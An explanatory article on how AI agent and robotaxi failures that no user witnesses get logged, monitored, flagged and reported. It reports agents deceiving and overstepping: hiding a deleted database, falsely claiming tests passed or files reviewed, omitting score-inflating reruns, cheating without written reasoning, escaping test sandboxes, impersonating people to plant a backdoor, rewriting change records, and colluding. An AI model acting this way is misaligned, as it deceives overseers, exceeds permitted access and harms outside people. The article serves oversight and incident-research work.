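# Detecting and reporting AI failures that no human user witnesses

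## How a failure becomes known when no user is present

An unwitnessed failure is an AI failure that no human user observes when it happens, although a bystander or victim may still feel its effects. The term applies mainly to agents and automated driving systems (ADS). An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It edits files, queries databases or sends email, often for hours with nobody at the screen. An ADS does the whole driving task within set conditions, which corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. A robotaxi with an ADS can drive between fares with nobody inside. A Level 2 system only steers and controls speed, and a human driver must keep watching the road, so the driver is normally there to see a failure.

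Most product complaints start with a user who saw something go wrong, but some AI failures have no such user. Suppose a company leaves an agent to merge duplicate customer records overnight. The agent merges the records of two people who share a name and birth date, overwriting one address with the other. It makes the same mistake a few hundred times, then logs the job as successful, so staff find a completed task in the morning. Or suppose an empty robotaxi, on its way to the next fare, clips a parked car at walking pace and drives on. The car's owner finds a scrape that evening and doesn't know who left it.

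Both cases are invented, but real ones come close. In slides from February 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sorted 127 frontal crashes that happened with an automated driving system engaged and gave parked vehicles their own category (NHTSA, 2026). Minor contact can also go unnoticed for a long time. A Waymo crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a passing car's mirror striking the mirror of a parked Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco on a Sunday morning in February 2025. Waymo became aware of the damage only on 6 March, though the robotaxi was not at fault. The public copy redacts the exact date of the crash, but since it was a Sunday in February, the delay was between 11 and 32 days. By contrast, Engadget's *A Tesla robotaxi inexplicably drove into a parked car* recounts a crash in Austin that people witnessed. The robotaxi grazed a parked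 Toyota after dropping off its passenger, with a safety monitor aboard and a YouTuber filming, and the public learned of it from the video.

### Why nobody notices

The simplest reason a failure goes unwitnessed is that no user was present. It is becoming normal for agents to work this way. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to operate in unconstrained environments. Most of those agents could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

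In other cases, people suffer the harm but cannot tell that an AI caused it. A customer whose parcels now go to a stranger will probably blame the courier or a careless clerk, and the owner of a scraped car will blame a human driver. They may complain, even to the right company, but nothing in their complaints points to an AI system, so anyone who later searches the complaints for AI failures will miss them.

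A failure can also leave no visible effect for weeks or months. According to the chronology in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google announced on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May without Google knowing. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards. Matias and Zhang recount that once that case was public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The speed suggests that much of the evidence was already in company records and that people had lacked a reason to look.

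Users can miss a failure even when they are present. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected one such case from social media. A coding agent told its user, who was watching the screen throughout, that it had saved files to disk, and it confirmed this both times the user asked for verification. But it had kept the material only in its working memory, and the data was lost when the software compressed that memory.

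### From event to record

For an unwitnessed failure to reach a public record through the company responsible, four things have to happen in order.

A failure that no user sees can be discovered later only if some trace of it survives. For an agent, the trace is usually a log of the commands it ran and the text it produced. Vehicles leave sensor recordings and telemetry, the data that a vehicle or program sends automatically to its maker or operator. If the customer database overwrites old addresses without keeping a history, and the agent's log records only that the merge succeeded, no evidence of the failure remains by morning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends what developers and deployers should retain for investigators, and it lists activity logs as useful evidence.

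Nobody reads all the logs, so something must then flag the trace. It could be a monitor, which is software, often a language model, that reads an agent's records and flags suspected failures. It could also be a jolt in a car's sensor data or a phone call from outside. In *What to do after a collision*, Waymo tells people at the scene that the car may drive on to find a safe place to stop, and that a signal on its dome light means the system is aware of an event. They can also exchange collision details with the company. Someone who returns to a scraped car hours later has no dome light to check and may not know which company to call. The victim of a bad database merge is even less able to report the harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) note that some model developers have no channel through which users or the public can report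 harm.

After a possible failure is flagged, a person has to recognise it as one. A reviewer who opens one of the merged customer records sees a real name beside a real address, and may well close the alert as a false alarm. The last step is for the company to report the failure to a regulator or the public. Even where the law requires a report, the duty may depend on the earlier steps. According to TechSpot, US rules give makers of automated vehicles five days to report a crash, counted from when they learn of it, so the deadline doesn't start running until someone at the company notices the crash.

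The chance that a failure gets all the way through is the product of the chances at each step:

P(reported) = P(trace) × P(flagged | trace) × P(recognised | flagged) × P(reported | recognised)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to failures that have passed the previous step. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.252, or about a quarter. Out of 400 failures, 360 would leave a trace, monitoring would flag 180 of those, reviewers would recognise 144, and the company would report about 101. About three quarters of the failures would go unreported, even though none of the four values looks alarming on its own. At these rates, 100 reports would imply about 400 failures.

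These conditions affect the estimate. If the company had measured its flagging rate over all failures, including those that left no trace, it would have found 0.45 instead of 0.5. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.9 would then count the lost traces twice and turn 100 reports into an estimate of about 440 events.

The formula also shows where improvement would help most. Perfect record-keeping would raise the first value from 0.9 to 1 and produce only a ninth more reports, while perfect flagging would double them. If the flagging value were actually 0.25, which an outsider could hardly rule out, the same 100 reports would represent nearly 800 events.

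Serious failures probably pass each step more easily than trivial ones, and a single set of probabilities hides this difference. Suppose 40 of the 400 failures are serious and have a 0.7 chance of reaching the record, while the other 360 are minor and have a 0.2 chance. The record then still holds 100 cases, 28 serious and 72 minor, so serious failures make up 28 per cent of the reports but only 10 per cent of the events. A reader who multiplied every recorded count by four would estimate 112 serious failures, when there were 40. Real values for these probabilities have to come from audits, planted tests or comparisons between independent lists of failures.

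### What public collections can see

Anyone outside the companies has to work with public collections of AI incidents, which mostly start with something that a person has already noticed and published. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers fill from published sources. According to the database's own history, its first dataset came from searching Google for keywords and reading promising links in the top three pages of results. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 third-party reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and by September 2026 its numbering had reached 1,697.

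The AI Incident Database can include almost any sort of harm, of any severity, from a robotaxi collision to a false court citation, but each incident needs a source. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors should establish a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, an affected party, and at least one source that supports the essentials. They should prefer regulators' notices, court filings and company disclosures, then independent reporting, and use a firsthand social media post only when no other direct evidence exists.

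These tests are reasonable for an archive that has to avoid printing rumours, but together they exclude most unwitnessed failures. The overnight merge has no source, and the scraped car has an owner and a date but no identifiable AI system. A harm that nobody has detected yet doesn't count as an incident, because Atherton and McGregor class alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" as an "issue". The database publishes its reporting lag, the gap between an incident's date and the first published report of it, but that figure can include only incidents that surfaced. The true delay is longer than the published one because the average leaves out failures that stay hidden permanently.

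The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with far less human labour. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a data supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could have; and unrelated news. The monitor covers international outlets daily and can pick up a story within days. It draws only on news reports, though a channel for open submissions is in development, so a story about misdirected parcels would enter only if a journalist had already connected it to AI. The monitor also gathers articles on an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to count as a separate event, so it suits a sudden crash better than a failure whose cause comes out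 slowly.

The OECD acknowledges that its data probably capture only a subset of incidents. Its analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, therefore tracks how the share of coverage shifts between themes such as child safety and cyberattacks. A theme's share may rise because there is more harm or because editors are more interested in it.

To get closer to the events, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched posts on X instead of press reports. In *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), they looked for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words for misbehaviour or shock and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap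 language model kept 183,420 of them, and a stronger model scored those from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Merging duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5 left 698 incidents.

The model's scoring was fairly reliable. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, while the two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Most of the cases are still weak, as 516 of the 698 had the lowest qualifying score.

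This method also catches small technical failures that no newspaper would print. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user typed commands to stop. Another misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases. When newspapers covered the study, the OECD monitor recorded all of the nearly 700 cases as one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), which shows that the monitor depends on the press.

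Every case still needed a person who noticed the failure, had an account on X and felt free to post about it. That person was usually the user, but the highest-scoring case came from a victim, a software maintainer who rejected an agent's code and then found that the agent had published a blog post attacking him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the method misses developers bound by confidentiality, users who do not recognise what they are seeing, and anyone on another platform. They think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, and that nobody can work out by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

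The method also doesn't count the interactions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't give a failure rate. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the study, while posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more online discussion is unlikely to explain the whole increase. More agents in use, worse behaviour or keener reporting could still explain it. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Centre's observatory, which still counts from posts on X, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total. If the counting method stayed the same, June's total was well below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March. With monthly totals varying that much, one doubling is weak evidence of a trend.

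METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compiled a list that barely depends on users' complaints. It contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's safety reports on its own models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. In none of the 44 did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging evidence that failures leave traces, though an agent that had wiped its logs would have been the least likely to make the list. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not catch or did not report. Because AI companies hold the logs, the Centre's observatory now wants them to monitor for serious incidents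 and disclose them, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

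## Recording and monitoring what unattended agents do

The overnight agent that merged the wrong customer records logged the job as successful and recorded little else. To find the mistake weeks later, someone would have to know which records the agent merged, what they contained before the merge, and why it treated two people as one. Besides activity logs, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* calls for documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used.

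### What a useful log contains

An activity log records all of an agent's inputs and outputs. The inputs include the user's prompt, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every task) and any outside text the agent read, such as web pages or email. Outside text can redirect an agent. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The attack needed no action from the user, who might well have noticed nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories leave out what investigators would need to explain why Copilot followed the instructions: the email as Copilot received it, the prompts that passed between its components, its reasoning and its output.

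The outputs include the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. A tool call shows what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what actually changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In the merge example, this record would let staff restore the right address.

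| Record | What it would hold for the overnight merge | What it would help an investigator to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instruction to merge duplicates, and any rule on what counts as one | Whether the mistake lay in the instruction or in the agent's work |
| Tool calls and results | Each merge command, both record numbers and the database's reply | Which customers the mistake affected |
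| State before and after | Both addresses as they stood before the merge | What the correct address was |
| Reasoning text | The agent's written grounds for treating two records as one person | Whether the agent overlooked a difference or noted it and went ahead |
| Versions | The model, the surrounding software and the database tool in use that night | Which other jobs ran on the same faulty setup |
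| Identifiers and times | The agent, session and account behind each change | Whether the agent or a clerk made the change |

Version numbers let investigators group failures that share a cause. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later suspected that several changes had combined to produce the flattery, though each had looked beneficial alone. Forming that suspicion would be hard without a record of what changed between versions. Rerunning a failure also requires the exact version and its settings, including those that control randomness.

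An identifier ties an action to a particular agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers and activity logs, and suggested that providers of online tools could restrict some services to agents that have an identifier. Inside a company, an identifier in the log distinguishes the agent's edits from a clerk's. It could be more useful outside the company, where a website's operator may see only an unfamiliar account making odd requests. But the identifier has to stay attached to the agent's actions. If an agent opens a new account for itself, its actions there can't be linked to it unless its developer has recorded that step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore asks developers to record how an agent gained access to each tool.

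The reasoning text that a model writes while working through a task can reveal a lot about its behavior. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the text showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests that the agent's code was supposed to pass. But reasoning text can be missing, and it can mislead because it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating step itself. Investigators should treat the tool calls as the main evidence of what an agent did, and the reasoning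 text as a useful but unreliable guide to why.

### How the record gets lost

Companies delete logs on a schedule. In 2025, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites a Google provision for keeping logs for 72 hours. Suppose complaints about misdirected parcels arrive evenly over the 120 days after the merge. Staff could still look up the merge for a quarter of the complaints with a 30-day log, and for one in 40 with a 72-hour log. Google disclosed the May break-ins in September, but a 30-day log of them would have expired by the end of June.

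Keeping logs for longer after a detected breach is sensible, but it helps most with failures that someone has already caught, and the logs of unnoticed failures are still deleted soonest. As a partial remedy, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that developers keep logs for longer wherever agents do risky work, such as advising on financial decisions or buying things through a user's account, even if nobody has reported a problem.

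The main objection to keeping more records is privacy, because a full log contains whatever the user typed and whatever the agent opened. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer by default stores nothing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says this may make a thorough investigation impossible, but that strict rules on who is eligible could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. For other customers, it suggests replacing names with anonymous identifiers, putting only redacted extracts into incident reports, and giving investigators fuller logs on request. These measures limit who reads the sensitive material, but someone could still steal it from where it is stored, and keeping it longer increases that risk. A business with a zero-retention agreement can still keep its own log, which may be the better place for records of an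 agent working on the business's own customer database.

Actions in other organisations' systems are harder to reconstruct. The developer's log can show the request its agent sent and the reply it received, but the other organisation holds the evidence of what changed, deletes records on its own schedule and may not know that an agent was involved. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe how their security firm spent 48 hours using only public data to trace reported activity by OpenAI agents that targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. They found that agents had got into staging environments, the test versions of websites. One piece of evidence was a wiki message in which an agent asked for help with its research task. An administrator had deleted the original, but a copy survived elsewhere. Other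 records were gone or out of reach, and Majid and colleagues could not rule out from public information that the agents had reached sensitive data.

### From log to alert

Since staff can't read every log, a typical monitoring pipeline applies cheap checks to everything and expensive ones to the little that remains.

Monitoring starts with fixed rules, which raise an alert if an agent contacts an address outside an approved list, deletes more than a set number of files or sends out an unusual amount of data. Rules take almost no computing power to run, they work instantly, and a reviewer can see why one fired. But they catch only problems that somebody anticipated. A limit on deletions would probably have missed the overnight merge, because the agent was making the kind of edit the job called for.

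The next monitor is a classifier, a program trained to sort records into suspicious and harmless, or a language model that reads the record and judges it against the task. Language models are now commonly used this way, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), and may review the agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. Such a monitor could notice that two merged customers had different phone numbers and had both placed orders that week, but only if the log included those fields.

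A person then opens the flagged run and decides whether something went wrong. If so, the reviewer escalates the case to people who can stop the agent, revoke its passwords, keep the logs from being routinely deleted and contact anyone affected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers either human review or an automated safeguard, such as blocking the action. An automatic block can prevent harm that a reviewer would discover only afterward, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

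### Why most alerts are false

A monitor's recall is the share of real failures it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. Precision depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs the monitor flags.

Take a company whose agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are failures. Its monitor has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. It catches 80 of the failures. It also flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,900 harmless runs, which is about 5,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 5,080 alerts, of which 80 are real, and the precision is 80 ÷ 5,080, or 1.6 per cent. In general:

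precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all runs that are failures, here 0.0001. The monitor classifies 99.5 per cent of harmless runs correctly but still produces more than 60 false alarms for every real failure, because harmless runs outnumber failures by about 10,000 to one.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A monitor that caught all 100 failures would have a precision of only 2 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05 per cent, would raise precision to about 14 per cent. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 12,500 harmless runs.

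Long runs make that harder. Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000. Over a run of 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1 per cent, which is double the rate in the example. A false positive rate therefore means little unless it comes with the unit the monitor judged, such as a single action or a whole run.

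The objection about cost also rests mainly on these numbers. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, 5,080 alerts take about 850 hours. Reviewers who have just dismissed 60 false alarms are also more likely to dismiss a real failure. The usual answer is to put a stronger and more expensive model between the first monitor and the reviewers. If that model keeps 90 per cent of the real failures and 2 per cent of the false alarms, 72 real failures and about 100 false alarms reach a person. Precision rises to 42 per cent and review takes about 29 hours, but the stronger model discards eight real failures that the first monitor had caught. The gain is also smaller if the two models make the same mistakes, because the stronger one will then pass on many more than 100 false alarms.

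The alert queue doesn't show how many failures the monitor missed, so a team that raises the threshold to make the queue manageable may miss more failures without noticing. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as a lower bound. It also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability evaluations it publishes, and acknowledges that this slows its results.

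### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI has described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time of the disclosure, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. OpenAI said this monitoring covers 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and that the rest comes mainly from custom and local setups. It also said that more serious alerts go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

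IT Brief Australia reports that the system covered tens of millions of coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed the alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

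A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read properly, so OpenAI has evidently avoided overwhelming its reviewers. The count also implies a very low false positive rate. Even if there were only ten million runs and every alert was false, the monitor would have wrongly flagged one run in 10,000 at this severity, a fiftieth of the rate in the worked example. The figures can't establish recall, because either a strict threshold or an absence of failures would produce few alerts.

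OpenAI's main evidence on that point is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is a good sign, but the test was fairly easy because employees report what they have seen. The result is little evidence about unwitnessed failures, which may be harder for a monitor to recognise too. A fairer test would use failures that somebody has planted or found independently.

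Reviewing an agent's actions within half an hour would stop an overnight job long before morning, but would be too late if the agent wiped a drive in seconds. IT Brief Australia notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

Anthropic has contributed mostly individual cases to the public evidence. Of the 44 incidents that METR has collected, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Thirteen of those concern Claude Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Another three of the 44 come from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company chose to describe, so they don't measure how often its agents misbehave.

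METR grades each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid discovery. The tiers correspond to the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases the agent did some of both. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Those five are the best argument in the collection for monitoring logs, because a user who was present might still have missed the problem, but the transcript contained the evidence.

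The collection cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and picked only the most interesting incidents after a quick review. Companies may also have missed incidents or kept them private.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Several cases in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. The best documented happened during a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran with several models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block malicious cyber activity. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It believes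 that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July, and that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The response was quick once the incident was discovered, but one agent had spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a public software project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Muncaster lists as one contributing factor that AISI had not built its monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. The evidence that something was wrong came from ordinary network security, which measures traffic and does not depend on knowing what the agent is trying to do.

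A real maintainer of the software project dealt with the agent, which posed as other people to win approval for its code. The maintainer would have had little chance of tracing those messages to a test at AISI, a problem that agent identifiers are supposed to solve. The Hacker News reports that the agent also rewrote part of the record of its changes when challenged. It is therefore less reassuring that METR found no agent in its collection had effectively erased its logs, because that finding concerns transcripts and other logs of the agent's own run. An investigator who had only the project's records would have been working from an altered history.

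Network security also caught another AISI case. A misconfigured test was impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for ways to cheat. It eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system. In both cases, the agent crossed a boundary that somebody was already monitoring. That kind of monitoring would not catch an agent that does its damage inside systems it has permission to use, as in the overnight merge.

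After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and was able to resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

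Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. More details had emerged by mid-August, including that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

A monitor that reads one run at a time may miss cooperation of this kind. At AISI, too, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and other agents found them and used what it had left behind. Each run's log would contain only part of the exchange, and that part might look harmless. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggested combining logs from several agents to find undesirable communication and to model how a malfunction spreads. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in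 emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a further reason to do so. In experiments with groups of Claude agents, the researchers found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and they warn that quirks that are benign in one agent might add up to a bad result across many. A monitor could then find nothing wrong in any single run even though the group had failed.

### Whether monitoring will keep working

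AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report AISI published in May 2026, based on 25 expert interviews, on how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could become less effective as models improve. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

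In one test, researchers gave models mathematics problems to answer without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only manage problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The test shows what a model can do without written reasoning, not how often it works that way in practice. Still, if a model can plan a fairly complicated action without writing the plan down, a clean reasoning log is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier. A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being observed.

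Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, and that the companies' rush to lock down their test environments after the summer doesn't fix this. Better containment would have helped at AISI, where the agents had open internet access, but it wouldn't help when an agent fails while using the access its job requires.

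Losing the reasoning text matters more for some failures than for others. In the overnight merge, the two original addresses would expose the mistake whatever the agent had written about it. But if an agent copies a customer file to a new server, the tool call may look identical whether the agent is making a backup its user wanted or taking data it shouldn't be moving. Without the reasoning, a monitor has to rely on the instructions and on what happens to the file next.

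## Systems that report their own failures

A self-report is a statement by an AI system that it failed or broke a rule. Monitoring infers what an agent did from records, but the agent carried out the job and could in principle report its own failures. For a self-report to be useful, the system must detect the failure, describe it correctly and send the report to someone who can act on it. Some cars have reported their own crashes since the 1990s, and even their much simpler reports can fail at each of these steps.

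### What a crashed car reports

A car with automatic crash notification calls for help when its occupants may be unable to. If its accelerometers measure a change in speed abrupt enough to pass a threshold, usually one linked to the airbags, the car places a call and sends a short message. New car models in the European Union have had to carry a system called eCall since 2018. Its message gives the public emergency services the time and the car's position, direction of travel and identification number. A voice line also opens so that the operator can talk to anyone in the car.

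Such thresholds suit injuries better than scrapes. US rules on event data recorders, the units that store a few seconds of data around a crash, set the trigger at a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Suppose a robotaxi weighing 2,000 kg rolls at 5 km/h into a parked car weighing 1,500 kg, and the two move on together. If we ignore the grip of the parked car's tyres, conservation of momentum gives the robotaxi's loss of speed:

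loss of speed = 5 km/h × 1,500 ÷ (2,000 + 1,500) ≈ 2.1 km/h

This is about a quarter of the trigger threshold. To reach the threshold, the robotaxi would have to hit the parked car at nearly 19 km/h, and a glancing scrape slows a car less than a square hit at the same speed.

If engineers lowered the threshold to 2 km/h, the car would report emergency stops as crashes. Hard braking, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, takes about 4.2 km/h off a car's speed in 150 milliseconds, which is twice the effect of the bump. Software can separate some of these cases because an impact produces a sharper jolt than braking does, but potholes and kerbs produce sharp jolts too. A robotaxi can also use its cameras and other sensors, but its maker still has to choose how faint a contact to report. Reporting fainter contacts means missing fewer scrapes but raising more false alarms.

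A system may also detect an impact but describe it wrongly, as a Cruise robotaxi did in October 2023 when it classified a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact. A correct message can fail to arrive, as when there is no mobile coverage, or it can go to someone other than the person harmed. For example, the owner of a scraped parked car receives neither an eCall nor the telemetry that a robotaxi sends to its operator.

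An agent has no sensor that detects most of its failures. For example, if it merges the records of two different customers, the database accepts the change just as it would accept a correct merger, so the agent would have to notice the mistake from the records themselves.

### What agents report without special training

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the chief executive of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In posts quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had hidden the deletion and falsely claimed its tests passed. He said he caught it when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

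The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

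Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving the restoration tools and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures are sensible partly because none relies on the agent to report its own mistakes.

Lemkin also had the agent write an apology, which he said contained lies or half-truths. A fluent apology is poor evidence that a model understands its error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six models judge which of several texts a teenager had written, then explain their mistakes after learning the answer. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations and used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 sessions, but the stereotype also influenced its judgments more than any other model's.

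The Replit case is one user's account, but larger tests have also found that agents often don't volunteer bad news. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In two thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those incomplete runs it didn't tell the user, which works out to about 53 per cent of all runs. Runs that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

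A short program can catch this kind of false report by comparing the list of files the agent should have read with its tool calls, so nobody has to judge the agent's honesty. A report that misleads without stating anything plainly false is harder to catch.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by their research group, Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Both struggled, and both reran nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements.

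The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. But the report did not mention the inflation, so anyone who relied on the report alone would have been misled about the result.

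### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit their failures. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

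In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had difficulty with this and wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which could fool an automated grader that counted poorly. In its confession, the model marked the instruction as not met.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that the model did not confess is higher. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22 per cent if it misbehaved in a fifth.

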